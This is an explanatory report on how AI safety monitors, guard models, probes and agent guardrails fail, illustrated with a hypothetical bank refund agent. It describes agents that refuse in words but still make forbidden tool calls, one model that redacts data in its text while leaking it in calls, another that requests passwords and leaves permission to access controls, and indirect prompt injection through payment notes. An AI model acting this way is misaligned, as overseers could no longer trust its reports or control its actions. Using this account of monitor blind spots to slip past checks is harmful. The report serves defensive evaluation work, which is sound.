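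Training on long prompts had the lowest miss rate of the repairs that kept false alarms low, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers built a system to move data in and out during training. The windowed probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. The researchers chose it for further experiments because it reliably outperformed the linear, attention and MultiMax probes, while a variant with a slightly lower error had much wider margins of error. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The study covers only one kind of misuse, and its long prompts are artificial.

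The best way to combine scores also depends on the task. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared methods on texts of at most 512 tokens, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe using only the last token's activations scored 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the average over all tokens. Averaging over only the model's response scored 0.932. Dilution can therefore matter even in short texts, and the maximum isn't always the best fix.

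Averaging is sometimes adequate for long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations in long answers. On one model, taking the maximum scored 0.783 and averaging scored 0.759, while on a larger model both scored 0.739. This may be because hallucinations are often spread throughout an answer, whereas a harmful request may occupy a single sentence.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

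Another fix is a cascade, which passes the probe's uncertain cases to a larger model. DeepMind's researchers found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could have a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Their best version passed roughly 8% of prompts to Flash. The margins of error were wide and often overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

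A cascade helps only if the probe is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In the example above, the plain average is −0.9997 for a 900,000-token text with a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. No practical threshold would separate the two, so a cascade built on that probe would pass the attack without consulting the larger model. An operator could avoid this by sending every text longer than the probe's tested range to the larger model, whatever the probe's score. The larger model would also have to work on long texts, where Flash did far better than Flash Lite.

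Thresholds can also cause errors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a method for keeping a probe's false alarm rate within a chosen limit. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, the limit was 10%, and the method used 100 harmless cases to choose the threshold. The calculated upper bound on the false alarm rate was 8.9%, with 95% confidence, but the rate on the test data was 18.7%. On another dataset, which had only 23 harmless cases, the method did not set a threshold. A bank with few examples of long letters might likewise set no threshold for them and have a person review them until it has more data.

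### Guard models and long texts

Guard models don't average token scores, but harmless text can also make them miss harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short passages, some harmful and some harmless, inside Wikipedia text that several guard models had judged safe. They tested 15 guard-model configurations on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. The average miss rate rose from 24.0% at the shortest length to 74.9% at the longest. The table shows five of the configurations.

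| Guard model | Harmful texts missed at 256 words | Harmful texts missed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 16.3% | 31.1% |
| PolyGuard | 8.1% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 12.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.9% | 85.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 58.6% | 100.0% |

The average false alarm rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, so complaints about blocked messages would probably not reveal the change.

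To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, long texts were also filled with copies of the harmful passage. The miss rate on these texts rose from 14.6% to 32.5%, or about 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the decline in detection therefore seems to come from the shrinking share of harmful text. In six of the models, attention to the harmful passage when the model produced its verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

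In another experiment, Chen and colleagues hid parts of long texts from these six models. The models flagged 47.8% of the harmful texts when nothing was hidden and 70.2% when the filler was hidden. When the researchers hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler, the models still flagged 24.0%. Some of their correct verdicts on long texts may therefore not have depended on the harmful passage.

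In prompts of 16,384 words, the guard models' detection rate was also about 31 percentage points higher for harmful passages at the start or end than for those in between. A developer who tests a filter by adding a threat to the end of a long letter could greatly overestimate how well it works.

Some guard models failed differently, by giving no readable verdict. At the longest length, this happened with WildGuard for 39.7% of texts. The researchers counted these cases as errors, but in a live system the result depends on the code around the model. If that code searches the output for the word "unsafe" and approves everything else, it will approve a text that has no readable verdict and report no error.

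The simplest fix is to divide a text into segments of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately, and flag the text if any segment is flagged. The researchers chose the segment size according to the length of the text and skipped splitting where it did not help. Across the six models, splitting raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. Each additional segment is another chance for a false alarm, as each additional token is for a probe that uses the maximum. Splitting can also cut a harmful passage in two. Overlapping segments would make this less likely but would require more computation.

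A second repair made certain parts of the model attend more strongly to the passages they already attended to most. It raised the F1 score less than the first repair did, to 76.4, but needed little more computation than running the model normally, and its flags were about as reliable as before.

When Chen and colleagues inserted harmful passages into real chatbot conversations, a less artificial test than using Wikipedia articles, the share the six models caught still fell by 41 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts.

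### Harmless documents can change a verdict

Added text doesn't have to be very long to affect a guard model. A system that uses retrieval might give its input filter both the customer's question and the passages it has found. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, first posted October 2025) tested whether adding such passages changes the verdict of five guard models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were instructed to act as guards.

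The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries and had each model judge every query twice, once alone and once with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages did not make the queries any less harmful, so a reliable guard model should have returned the same verdict both times. The researchers measured how often it did not:

flip rate = items whose verdict changed / all items tested

The flip rate averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and about 90% of its flips were from correct to wrong.

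The researchers generated 54,179 responses with eight language models to test guard models that check answers. Each guard model judged every response twice, once with the original query and once with the passages added to the query. On average, adding the passages flipped 8.4% of verdicts. The responses had no safety labels, so the researchers examined 150 flips by hand and found that 64% changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

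A guard model's stability can differ between queries and responses. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable model on queries but the least stable on responses. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses. An operator who moves a guard model from checking inputs to checking outputs should therefore test it again.

One passage alone caused many of the flips, and using as many as ten had only a modest further effect on most models. This differs from the gradual decline in *LongGuard* and suggests that the form of the input matters as well as its length. She and colleagues suspect that guard models associate informational text with safe content. Their results on 1,569 harmless queries fit this explanation. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only 33% of those changes were for the worse, because adding passages often corrected false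 alarms.

It is less clear whether the topic of the added text matters. She and colleagues found that passages related to the query usually caused more flips than random ones, although two of the five models flipped more often with random passages when judging queries. In *LongGuard*, guard models caught slightly more harmful passages when the filler was on the same topic. The two studies used different models and measures, and a flip can be an improvement, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

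She and colleagues tried two general remedies:

- **More reasoning.** Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. GPT-oss-20B used up its token limit while reasoning and returned no verdict in about 20% of cases.
- **A clearer instruction.** The researchers told the models to ignore the retrieved passages. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five models on queries and all five on responses. But on queries, a larger share of the remaining flips was for the worse in four of the five models.

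The bank can avoid much of this problem by checking the customer's question before the system adds any passages. It could scan the passages separately if they also need screening. For a system that already checks the question and passages together, the flip rate is a convenient test because it requires no labelled examples. But a low flip rate does not mean a guard model is accurate, since a model that approves everything never changes its verdict.

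### Text that the check never processes

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a text is too long, the surrounding software might cut off the end, reject the request or skip the check. If it cuts off the end and returns a normal verdict, the operator cannot tell from the verdict that part of the text went unchecked.

ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, has a window of 8,192 tokens. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares guard models on full records of agents' work. These records were too long for ShieldGemma, so the researchers gave it one exchange at a time. They counted a run as unsafe if ShieldGemma flagged any exchange between the user and the agent, but ignored its verdicts on exchanges that began with a tool's result. As a result, the final verdict did not cover some of the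 agent's actions.

In *LongGuard*, ShieldGemma flagged no texts of 16,384 words or more, which were well beyond its context window. It therefore scored 100% on the harmless texts and 0% on the harmful ones. An operator who tested it only on harmless long documents would have seen a perfect score.

Input limits can also depend on settings that customers control. In July 2025, the AI company Arthur raised the limit of its toxicity classifier from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens and began splitting text for another classifier. In the release notes, *July 16, 2025* (2025), Tatsumi told customers who run the software on their own servers to update the limit in their settings. A customer who missed the notice might assume the new version handled longer texts.

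### Products that report a skipped scan

Google Cloud's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, used to have a token limit. In mid-2025, the *Model Armor overview* stated that above the limit, "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". The limit was only 2,000 tokens for the filter that detects attempts to override a model's instructions.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) announced a separate result for skipped scans on July 28, 2025. On August 25, 2026, the company raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for that filter and for those that detect harmful content. According to the current Google Cloud documentation, a filter can return three results:

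| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MATCH_FOUND | The filter detected something |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | The text was within the limit, and the filter detected nothing |
| EXECUTION_SKIPPED | The text exceeded the limit, and the filter did not detect anything |

The third result comes with a message that the text exceeded the token limit. An application can then split the text, send it to another check or ask a person to review it.

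The application still has to use this information. Model Armor also returns an overall result, which is either match or no match. According to the Google Cloud reference documentation, a separate field shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran. If the bank's code uses only the overall result, it could approve a letter because no filter found a match, even though some filters had skipped it.

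Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 MB and scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. The documented rule for reporting skipped scans covers token limits but not the web address limit, so an operator should test what happens when the 257th address is malicious. The personal-data filter has a limit of 0.5 MB, or about 130,000 tokens of English. A document that fits within this limit in English could exceed it in Hindi, because each Devanagari character usually takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

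A NO_MATCH_FOUND result for a text within the limit does not show that the filter works well at that length. Before accepting long uploads, the bank should insert the same harmful passages at the start, middle and end of real customer letters of different lengths. It should also test the unaltered letters, because a filter might catch every harmful passage only by flagging nearly every long document.

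## Single-message filters in conversations and agents

In the failures described so far, the harm was in the text that the check received. In a long conversation or an agent's run, the harm may come from a combination of individually harmless messages, or from an action that the agent never mentions to the user. A filter can then classify every message correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. The bank became exposed to this problem in its third expansion, when it gave the assistant a tool for refunding fees.

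### One refund, step by step

Suppose the bank has charged a customer a 480-rupee transfer fee twice, and the customer asks for one charge back. The agent finds the fee but copies the amount from a different line, so it refunds 4,800 rupees.

| Step | What happens | What the bank's checks see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The customer writes that the bank charged the fee twice | A harmless complaint |
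| 2. Look-up | The agent asks a tool for the month's transactions | Nothing |
| 3. Tool result | The tool returns the list, including notes that other people attached to their payments | Nothing |
| 4. Refund | The agent requests a refund of 4,800 rupees | Nothing, because employees approve only refunds above 5,000 rupees |
| 5. Confirmation | The tool replies that the refund went through | Nothing |
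| 6. Answer | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way | A sentence with no personal data and no figure to compare with the fee schedule |

The checks scan only the first and last steps, and correctly classify both texts as harmless. Scanning step 4 as well would not be enough, because a refund of 4,800 rupees looks ordinary without the transaction list from step 3.

Small changes to this run would create other problems. The customer might ask for five such refunds in one conversation and take 24,000 rupees without an employee seeing any of the requests. A note attached to a payment might contain an instruction to the agent (an indirect prompt injection). The bank might divide the work among several agents and leave one of them without checks.

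### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so an operator might expect a model that refuses in words not to use its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models worked as agents in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, with mock tools and planted personal data. Of the 17,420 runs, 13,533 involved a harmful request and the rest a legitimate one.

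The study scores the model's final message and its tool calls separately. A run is text-safe if the final message contains a refusal and none of the planted data. It is tool-safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The study's main measure, GAP, counts the runs that are text-safe but not tool-safe. A second measure, LEAK, counts the runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call and revealed planted data in its final message.

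Some runs included an instruction to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Among the runs with that instruction and a harmful request, 219 (about 5%) were still GAP cases, and all six models had some. Nearly half of the cases were in the legal scenarios, where models often refused in words when confidentiality came up but still made the call.

A dashboard that counts refusals as successes also counts those that came with a forbidden call, so the share of such refusals is the more useful number for an operator who monitors refusals. Under the safety instruction, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under an instruction that encouraged tool use, it reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

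Such measurements therefore depend on the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of harmful-request runs when the prompt included the safety instruction, 31% when it was neutral and 16% when it encouraged tool use. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided them in 80% of runs, far more than the other models, but mainly because it used no tools at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. If a product team made its assistant more willing to use tools, the assistant could lose much of its apparent safety.

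In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its text but included the real values in the tool call. A personal-data filter that reads only text would approve such a run. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. The controls blocked that request, but the model would have had the same tools in a system without those controls.

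The study has several limits:

- The mock tools had no logins or permissions and returned all their data whatever the query. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden.
- A program detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". A language model agreed with it in 97.1% of the cases checked, and most disagreements were refusals that the program had missed, so the GAP figures are probably slightly low.
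- Tool calls come before the final message. Some models may have looked up the data, recognised the problem and then declined to pass the data on, which is less serious than claiming to refuse while carrying out the request.

The last limit matters less for actions that are hard to reverse. If the bank's agent issues a refund and then refuses in words, the money has still left the bank.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat and tool use more directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts in groups of three, with each group presenting the same request as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus adversarial pressure. For the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they measured how often it made a forbidden call in the matching tool versions.

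| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66%, applies only under pressure, and the range for ordinary tool use is 10% to 52%. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe call. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

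These were open models of modest size, and the researchers recorded the calls without executing them. The tool versions also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's activations that distinguished harmful chat requests from harmless ones. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the pattern was weaker, so a probe could use it as a warning. Restoring the pattern to its chat strength was a poor remedy. It removed 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

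### Instructions that arrive in a tool result

Guard models built for chat can also miss harmful actions. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on a small set of written tool calls, where it missed 15% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable calls. In his test on AgentDojo, where tool results contain instructions from an outsider, it missed 46% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate requests.

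The AgentDojo test used only 35 injected instructions, and the guard model saw them without the rest of the run, so the results are weak evidence of how well the guard would protect a live agent. But the test shows why the source of an instruction matters. "Send 4,000 rupees to this account" is an ordinary request when it comes from the account holder, but an attempted theft when it appears in a stranger's payment note.

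Ray isolated this effect with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and the same texts, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A filter that reads only the action cannot beat guessing, which would rank 50% of pairs correctly. A 7-billion-parameter judge that was also given the sources ranked 96.7% correctly, with ties counting as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge ranked 56.1% correctly because it gave both cases the same score in most pairs.

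The bank's filter would therefore need a record of where each instruction came from, and it would have to be capable enough to use that record. If the application pastes the customer's message and the transaction notes into one block of text, even a capable filter may not be able to tell the two apart.

### Handovers between agents

Suppose the bank uses one agent to work out what the customer wants, a second to issue refunds, and a third to write the answer. If the bank built them with OpenAI's Agents SDK, the second agent could easily go unchecked. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output.

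Developers attach these guardrails to individual agents, so the refund agent's settings could list both kinds even though neither runs after a handover. A test might not expose this. If an engineer messages the refund agent directly, that agent is both the first and the last in the run, so both guardrails work.

A filter can also act too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the JavaScript version of the toolkit, explains that input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may use a tool before the guardrail stops the run. The bank's filter, for example, could correctly flag a request only after the refund had gone through. Developers can avoid this by changing a setting so that the agent waits for the guardrail.

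A third kind, the tool guardrail, runs whenever an agent calls the tool it is attached to. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which for the bank means the refund tool. But tool guardrails cover only functions that developers define themselves in the toolkit, not built-in tools such as the one that runs shell commands. Applications built with the toolkit also don't inherit the automatic review of actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

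A code sample on the *Guardrails* page shows how easily a check can fail without an error. The guardrail is supposed to stop requests for help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it lets those requests through and stops all others. The sample includes a test that would reveal the mistake, because it sends an equation and prints a message if the guardrail doesn't stop it. A similar sample in *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition.

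### What can replace a single-message filter

The main alternatives differ in what they read and when they can act. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including messages, tool calls and tool results.

| Alternative | What it reads | When it can act | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level risk score | All messages so far | After each message | Harm builds up in ways its developers anticipated |
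| Trajectory guard | The record of a run | Usually after the run | Someone can still undo the damage |
| Step-level guard | The record so far and the proposed tool call | Before each call | The record contains what is needed to judge the call |
| Guard trained across interfaces | Messages, conversations or trajectories | Wherever the operator installs it | New formats resemble those in training |
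| Fixed rule | The details of a call and running totals | Before each call | The rule is right, and so is the data it uses |

### Scoring a whole conversation

Long conversations can weaken a model's own safety training as well as the filters around it. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. It then began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and in October 2025 it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. That figure covers only the models' responses, so a company that adds its own filter still has to test the filter on long conversations.

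*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the kind of harm that a single-message filter misses. The conversation as a whole violates a policy although every message scores below the filter's threshold, and a score that uses the conversation history could detect the violation. At the bank, for example, someone might ask a series of small questions about a relative's account and learn the branch from one answer, the date the salary arrives from another, and the employer from a third.

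Their first solution combines three signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its original topic, using numerical representations of the text.
- **Accumulation** tracks how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation, with more weight on sensitive details.
- **Compliance** measures whether the model's refusals have become less frequent over recent messages.

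The score is a weighted sum, 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance, with each signal on a scale from 0 to 1. In a test on generated conversations of eight user messages each, it ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one only 59.8% of the time. It did worst on conversations that gradually gathered personal details, where it was right 15.9% of the time. The harmless conversations in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the name detector found more names in them than in the harmful conversations, which were about invented people.

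The researchers then trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine these signals with others, such as the length of each reply. It did far better on conversations like those in its training data, but much of the improvement disappeared on conversations that differed from them.

| Test conversations | Harmful conversation ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Same kinds of harm as in training | 99.3% |
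| Same kinds, trained and tested with more varied wording | 82.9% |
| Unseen kind: gradual pressure on the model | 100% |
| Unseen kind: a prohibited request in fragments | 44.7% |
| Unseen kind: personal details gathered over time | 0% |

CRA-Net ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly when people wrote the harmful conversations. But it caught only 20.7% of the harmful conversations at the threshold the researchers had chosen using generated ones. Most of their scores had fallen below the threshold, even though the scores were still in roughly the right order. The 91.9% may also overstate how well CRA-Net recognizes harm, since the harmful and harmless conversations came from different datasets and could have differed in other ways.

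Another version of CRA-Net was extremely sensitive to its threshold. It flagged all the ordinary chatbot conversations in one sample at 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper reports that this version caught 90% of the harmful test conversations at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. Raising the threshold cannot catch more conversations if their scores stay the same, so the measurements need repeating.

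A simpler approach is to give an ordinary guard model the whole conversation. On the human-written test, the smallest Qwen3Guard model ranked 99.7% of pairs correctly. A small version of Llama Guard 3 ranked 69.5% correctly, compared with 99.6% on generated conversations. Each human-written conversation had three user messages, so these results don't show whether either model would work with fifty. This approach replaces the assumption that messages can be judged one at a time with an assumption about conversation length.

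### Judging whole runs and single steps

A trajectory guard checks a run after it ends, so it can use the whole run as context, which makes it useful for audits. In the bank's refund run, however, the customer already has the 4,800 rupees by then. A step-level guard checks the refund before the tool executes it, but has only the earlier steps as context.

A guard that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at the other. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on three sets of whole trajectories and two sets of single steps. The table shows average F1 scores.

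| Guard | Whole trajectories | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 63.3 | 69.2 |
| AgentDoG, built from Qwen3-4B to judge trajectories | 77.8 | 61.1 |
| TS-Guard, built to judge steps | 58.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, built for chat | 19.1 | 38.6 |
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 84.1 |

AgentDoG's extra training raised its score on whole trajectories by 14.5 points but lowered its score on single steps by 8.1. A bank that chose it for its trajectory score and installed it in front of the refund tool would have been better off with the general model, at least by the single-step score. False alarms seem to be the main reason for the drop. In a further analysis, AgentDoG correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones, while the general model correctly classified 22.2% of unsafe examples and 98.9% of safe ones.

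Qwen3Guard failed more completely on one of the two sets of steps than its average suggests. Its F1 score was 77.3 on the other set but zero on this one, which means it caught none of the unsafe actions in that set. It still classified about 71% of the set correctly because most of the actions were safe.

StepGuard's developers chose training examples to try to avoid such failures. A program generated pairs of runs that were identical up to a risky step, where the agent acted unsafely in one and safely in the other, so the guard had to judge the action itself. It also generated harmless runs with the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool such as "refund" as a sign of danger. Adding these harmless runs raised the F1 score on one set of steps from 69.2 to 75.2.

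Zheng and colleagues then installed StepGuard in working agents. On two tests with injected instructions, it reduced successful attacks by 77% on average, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. On a third test, in which the users' own requests were harmful, the agent's score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but its completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. StepGuard was trained only on synthetic runs, and the tests did not cover very long tasks or groups of agents.

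### Training one guard on several formats

An operator who uses separate guards for messages, conversations and trajectories has several sets of preconditions to track. Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UNIGUARD*, 2026) tried to train one small model to cover all three formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats. For instance, a request for someone's private data might also appear as a conversation, a single agent's trajectory and a trajectory involving several agents. Training rewarded the guard for giving all versions of a case similar internal representations.

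The researchers trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model further and tested it on three benchmarks whose formats differed from the training data. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points. It gained 57 points on agent trajectories, and 61 and 18 points on two tests that required applying an unfamiliar policy. On ordinary messages and responses, its average score fell by only 0.35 points. The specialised guards did less well outside their own area. One built to detect policy violations did well on one of the policy tests but failed on the trajectories.

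The new formats were partly familiar because the training data included agents' runs in a different layout. The average also doesn't show that the guard can judge a single step before it happens, the task on which AgentDoG fell behind.

Changing the format can also make a guard's confidence misleading. Pham and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Every public guard model they tested had a gap of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. A cascade like those described earlier would then pass on the wrong cases. UniGuard's training reduced the gap by an average of 35 points compared with the model it started from.

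### How false alarms accumulate

Judging every step adds chances for a false alarm, just as splitting a long text into segments does. If the false alarm rate per step is f, a run has n steps and the errors are independent, then:

share of harmless runs flagged = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of 1% per step and 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| False alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
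|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | Almost 100% |

The guard would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per step, or one in 5,000, to flag no more than 1% of harmless 50-step runs. Confirming a rate that low would take about 15,000 harmless steps with no false alarms, by the same calculation as for the language tests.

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A guard that flags a word in the customer's first message may flag it again at every step that includes that message. The share of runs affected could range from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one. An operator should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per step.

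Misses can also accumulate over a run. Suppose a run contains three harmful payments and the guard misses 10% of such payments. If the agent continues after a block, the chance that at least one harmful payment goes through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

These formulas also assume that a block doesn't affect what the agent does next. Ray tested this by running a small agent 949 times with each of two guards and 949 times without one. The stricter guard reduced successful attacks from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. On a group of office tasks where no attack succeeded even without a guard, task success fell from 26% to 16%. The bank could see a similar drop in success on tasks that never needed protection.

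In a second experiment, Ray compared matching runs with and without a guard. The stricter guard stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. The more lenient guard stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes the new successes to blocked agents taking a different route, though some could be due to random variation between runs. Testing a guard on recorded runs would miss this effect, because the agent's recorded actions can't change in response to a block.

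### Fixed rules on tool calls

The bank could control some of its risks without relying on a language model's judgment. A program could compare each refund with the fee in the transaction database and reject a refund of 4,800 rupees when the fee was 480. A daily limit of 5,000 rupees per customer, like the cap on transfers described earlier, would block the second of the five refunds. Both rules work the same way in English and Hindi, and in conversations of any length.

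Fixed rules still work only if the database is right and every refund passes through them, and a daily limit also needs a trusted clock. Rules applied to each call separately, like those in *Mind the GAP*, can also miss harm that comes from several calls that are each acceptable. The daily limit avoids this for refunds because it keeps a running total.

Ray proves that a check which acts before each irreversible action can enforce only rules whose violations are visible by then. Such a check can enforce "Never refund more than the fee" but not "Send a receipt after every refund", because the receipt comes after the agent requests the refund. The bank could instead forbid a new refund while an earlier receipt is outstanding, which a program can check in advance.

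One 2026 study found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the policy requirements it examined. Such rules wouldn't necessarily prevent 74% of the harm, because the requirements that need interpretation, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint is genuine, could account for more of the risk.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested fixed rules on real models. In some runs, a program blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, this lowered the share of runs that leaked data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without it, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points. The rules seem to have blocked the attempts without discouraging them, so the same attempts would probably start to succeed if someone switched the rules off.

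A rule can also stop working while it is switched on. If the bank's engineers rename the refund tool but the rule still refers to the old name, the rule will silently fail to block anything. A contradiction within the rules can have the same effect. Ray proves that for a sufficiently expressive rule language, no program can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block an action. A program can determine this for a simpler language that covers spending caps, quotas and revoked permissions. That analysis would catch a contradictory rule but not the renamed tool, because the rule with the old name would still be valid.

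## Checks that assume a fixed model, an isolated test environment or an attentive reviewer

If the refund tool is renamed but the bank's rule still uses the old name, the rule stops working even though customers send the same messages as before. Other checks also depend on things outside the text they examine. A probe assumes that nobody has changed the model it monitors. Some safety tests assume that the test environment is isolated from real systems, and an approval step assumes that an employee reads each request. The operator can't check these assumptions by measuring the length or language of incoming messages.

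### A probe after a model update

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its model, training it further on past customer conversations to improve its tone. Fine-tuning changes the model's activations but not the probe's weights. The probe still scores every message, but the scores may no longer mean the same thing.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two fairly small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the same probes. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of what it should detect above a random example of anything else. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

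| Change to the model | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUC | Probes that fell below 0.70 AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same kind of fine-tuning on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The damage also depended on what the probe was for. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 AUC, compared with 8% of the probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

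AUC can understate the practical effect. Probes that detect harmful prompts lost a median of only 0.024 AUC, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold, so an operator who keeps the old threshold could see both error rates change even if AUC stays the same.

The information a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning but is arranged differently. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labelled examples. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a formula that converts the new activations into their old equivalents, so that the old probe would work on them. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard for counting a probe as repaired was lenient (regaining half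 the lost AUC, or getting back above 0.70), but the personal-data probes returned to roughly their original scores. The method requires activations from the old version, which an operator may not have kept.

A classifier's confidence is a poor indicator of whether a model update has made it inaccurate. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on a model's numerical representations of texts, then added random noise to those representations to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 (chance level), but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 80%.

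The collapse is weak evidence of how ordinary updates behave. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as a shift of about 1 degree, but by their formula it would turn a representation by about 30 degrees, because small changes to about 900 numbers add up. They also caution that real updates may behave differently, and Duan's real updates did far less damage.

Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to build probes that still work when the model changes, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Their probes use the distances between a text's activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts, which may stay similar across models even when the activations themselves differ. On one safety dataset, moving a probe to a different model lowered its average AUC from 0.95 to 0.86. Model updates also degraded these probes less than they degraded standard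 ones. But some transfers failed even though the new model's activations contained the necessary information, so a bank would still have to test a portable probe after each move.

### Refusals after fine-tuning

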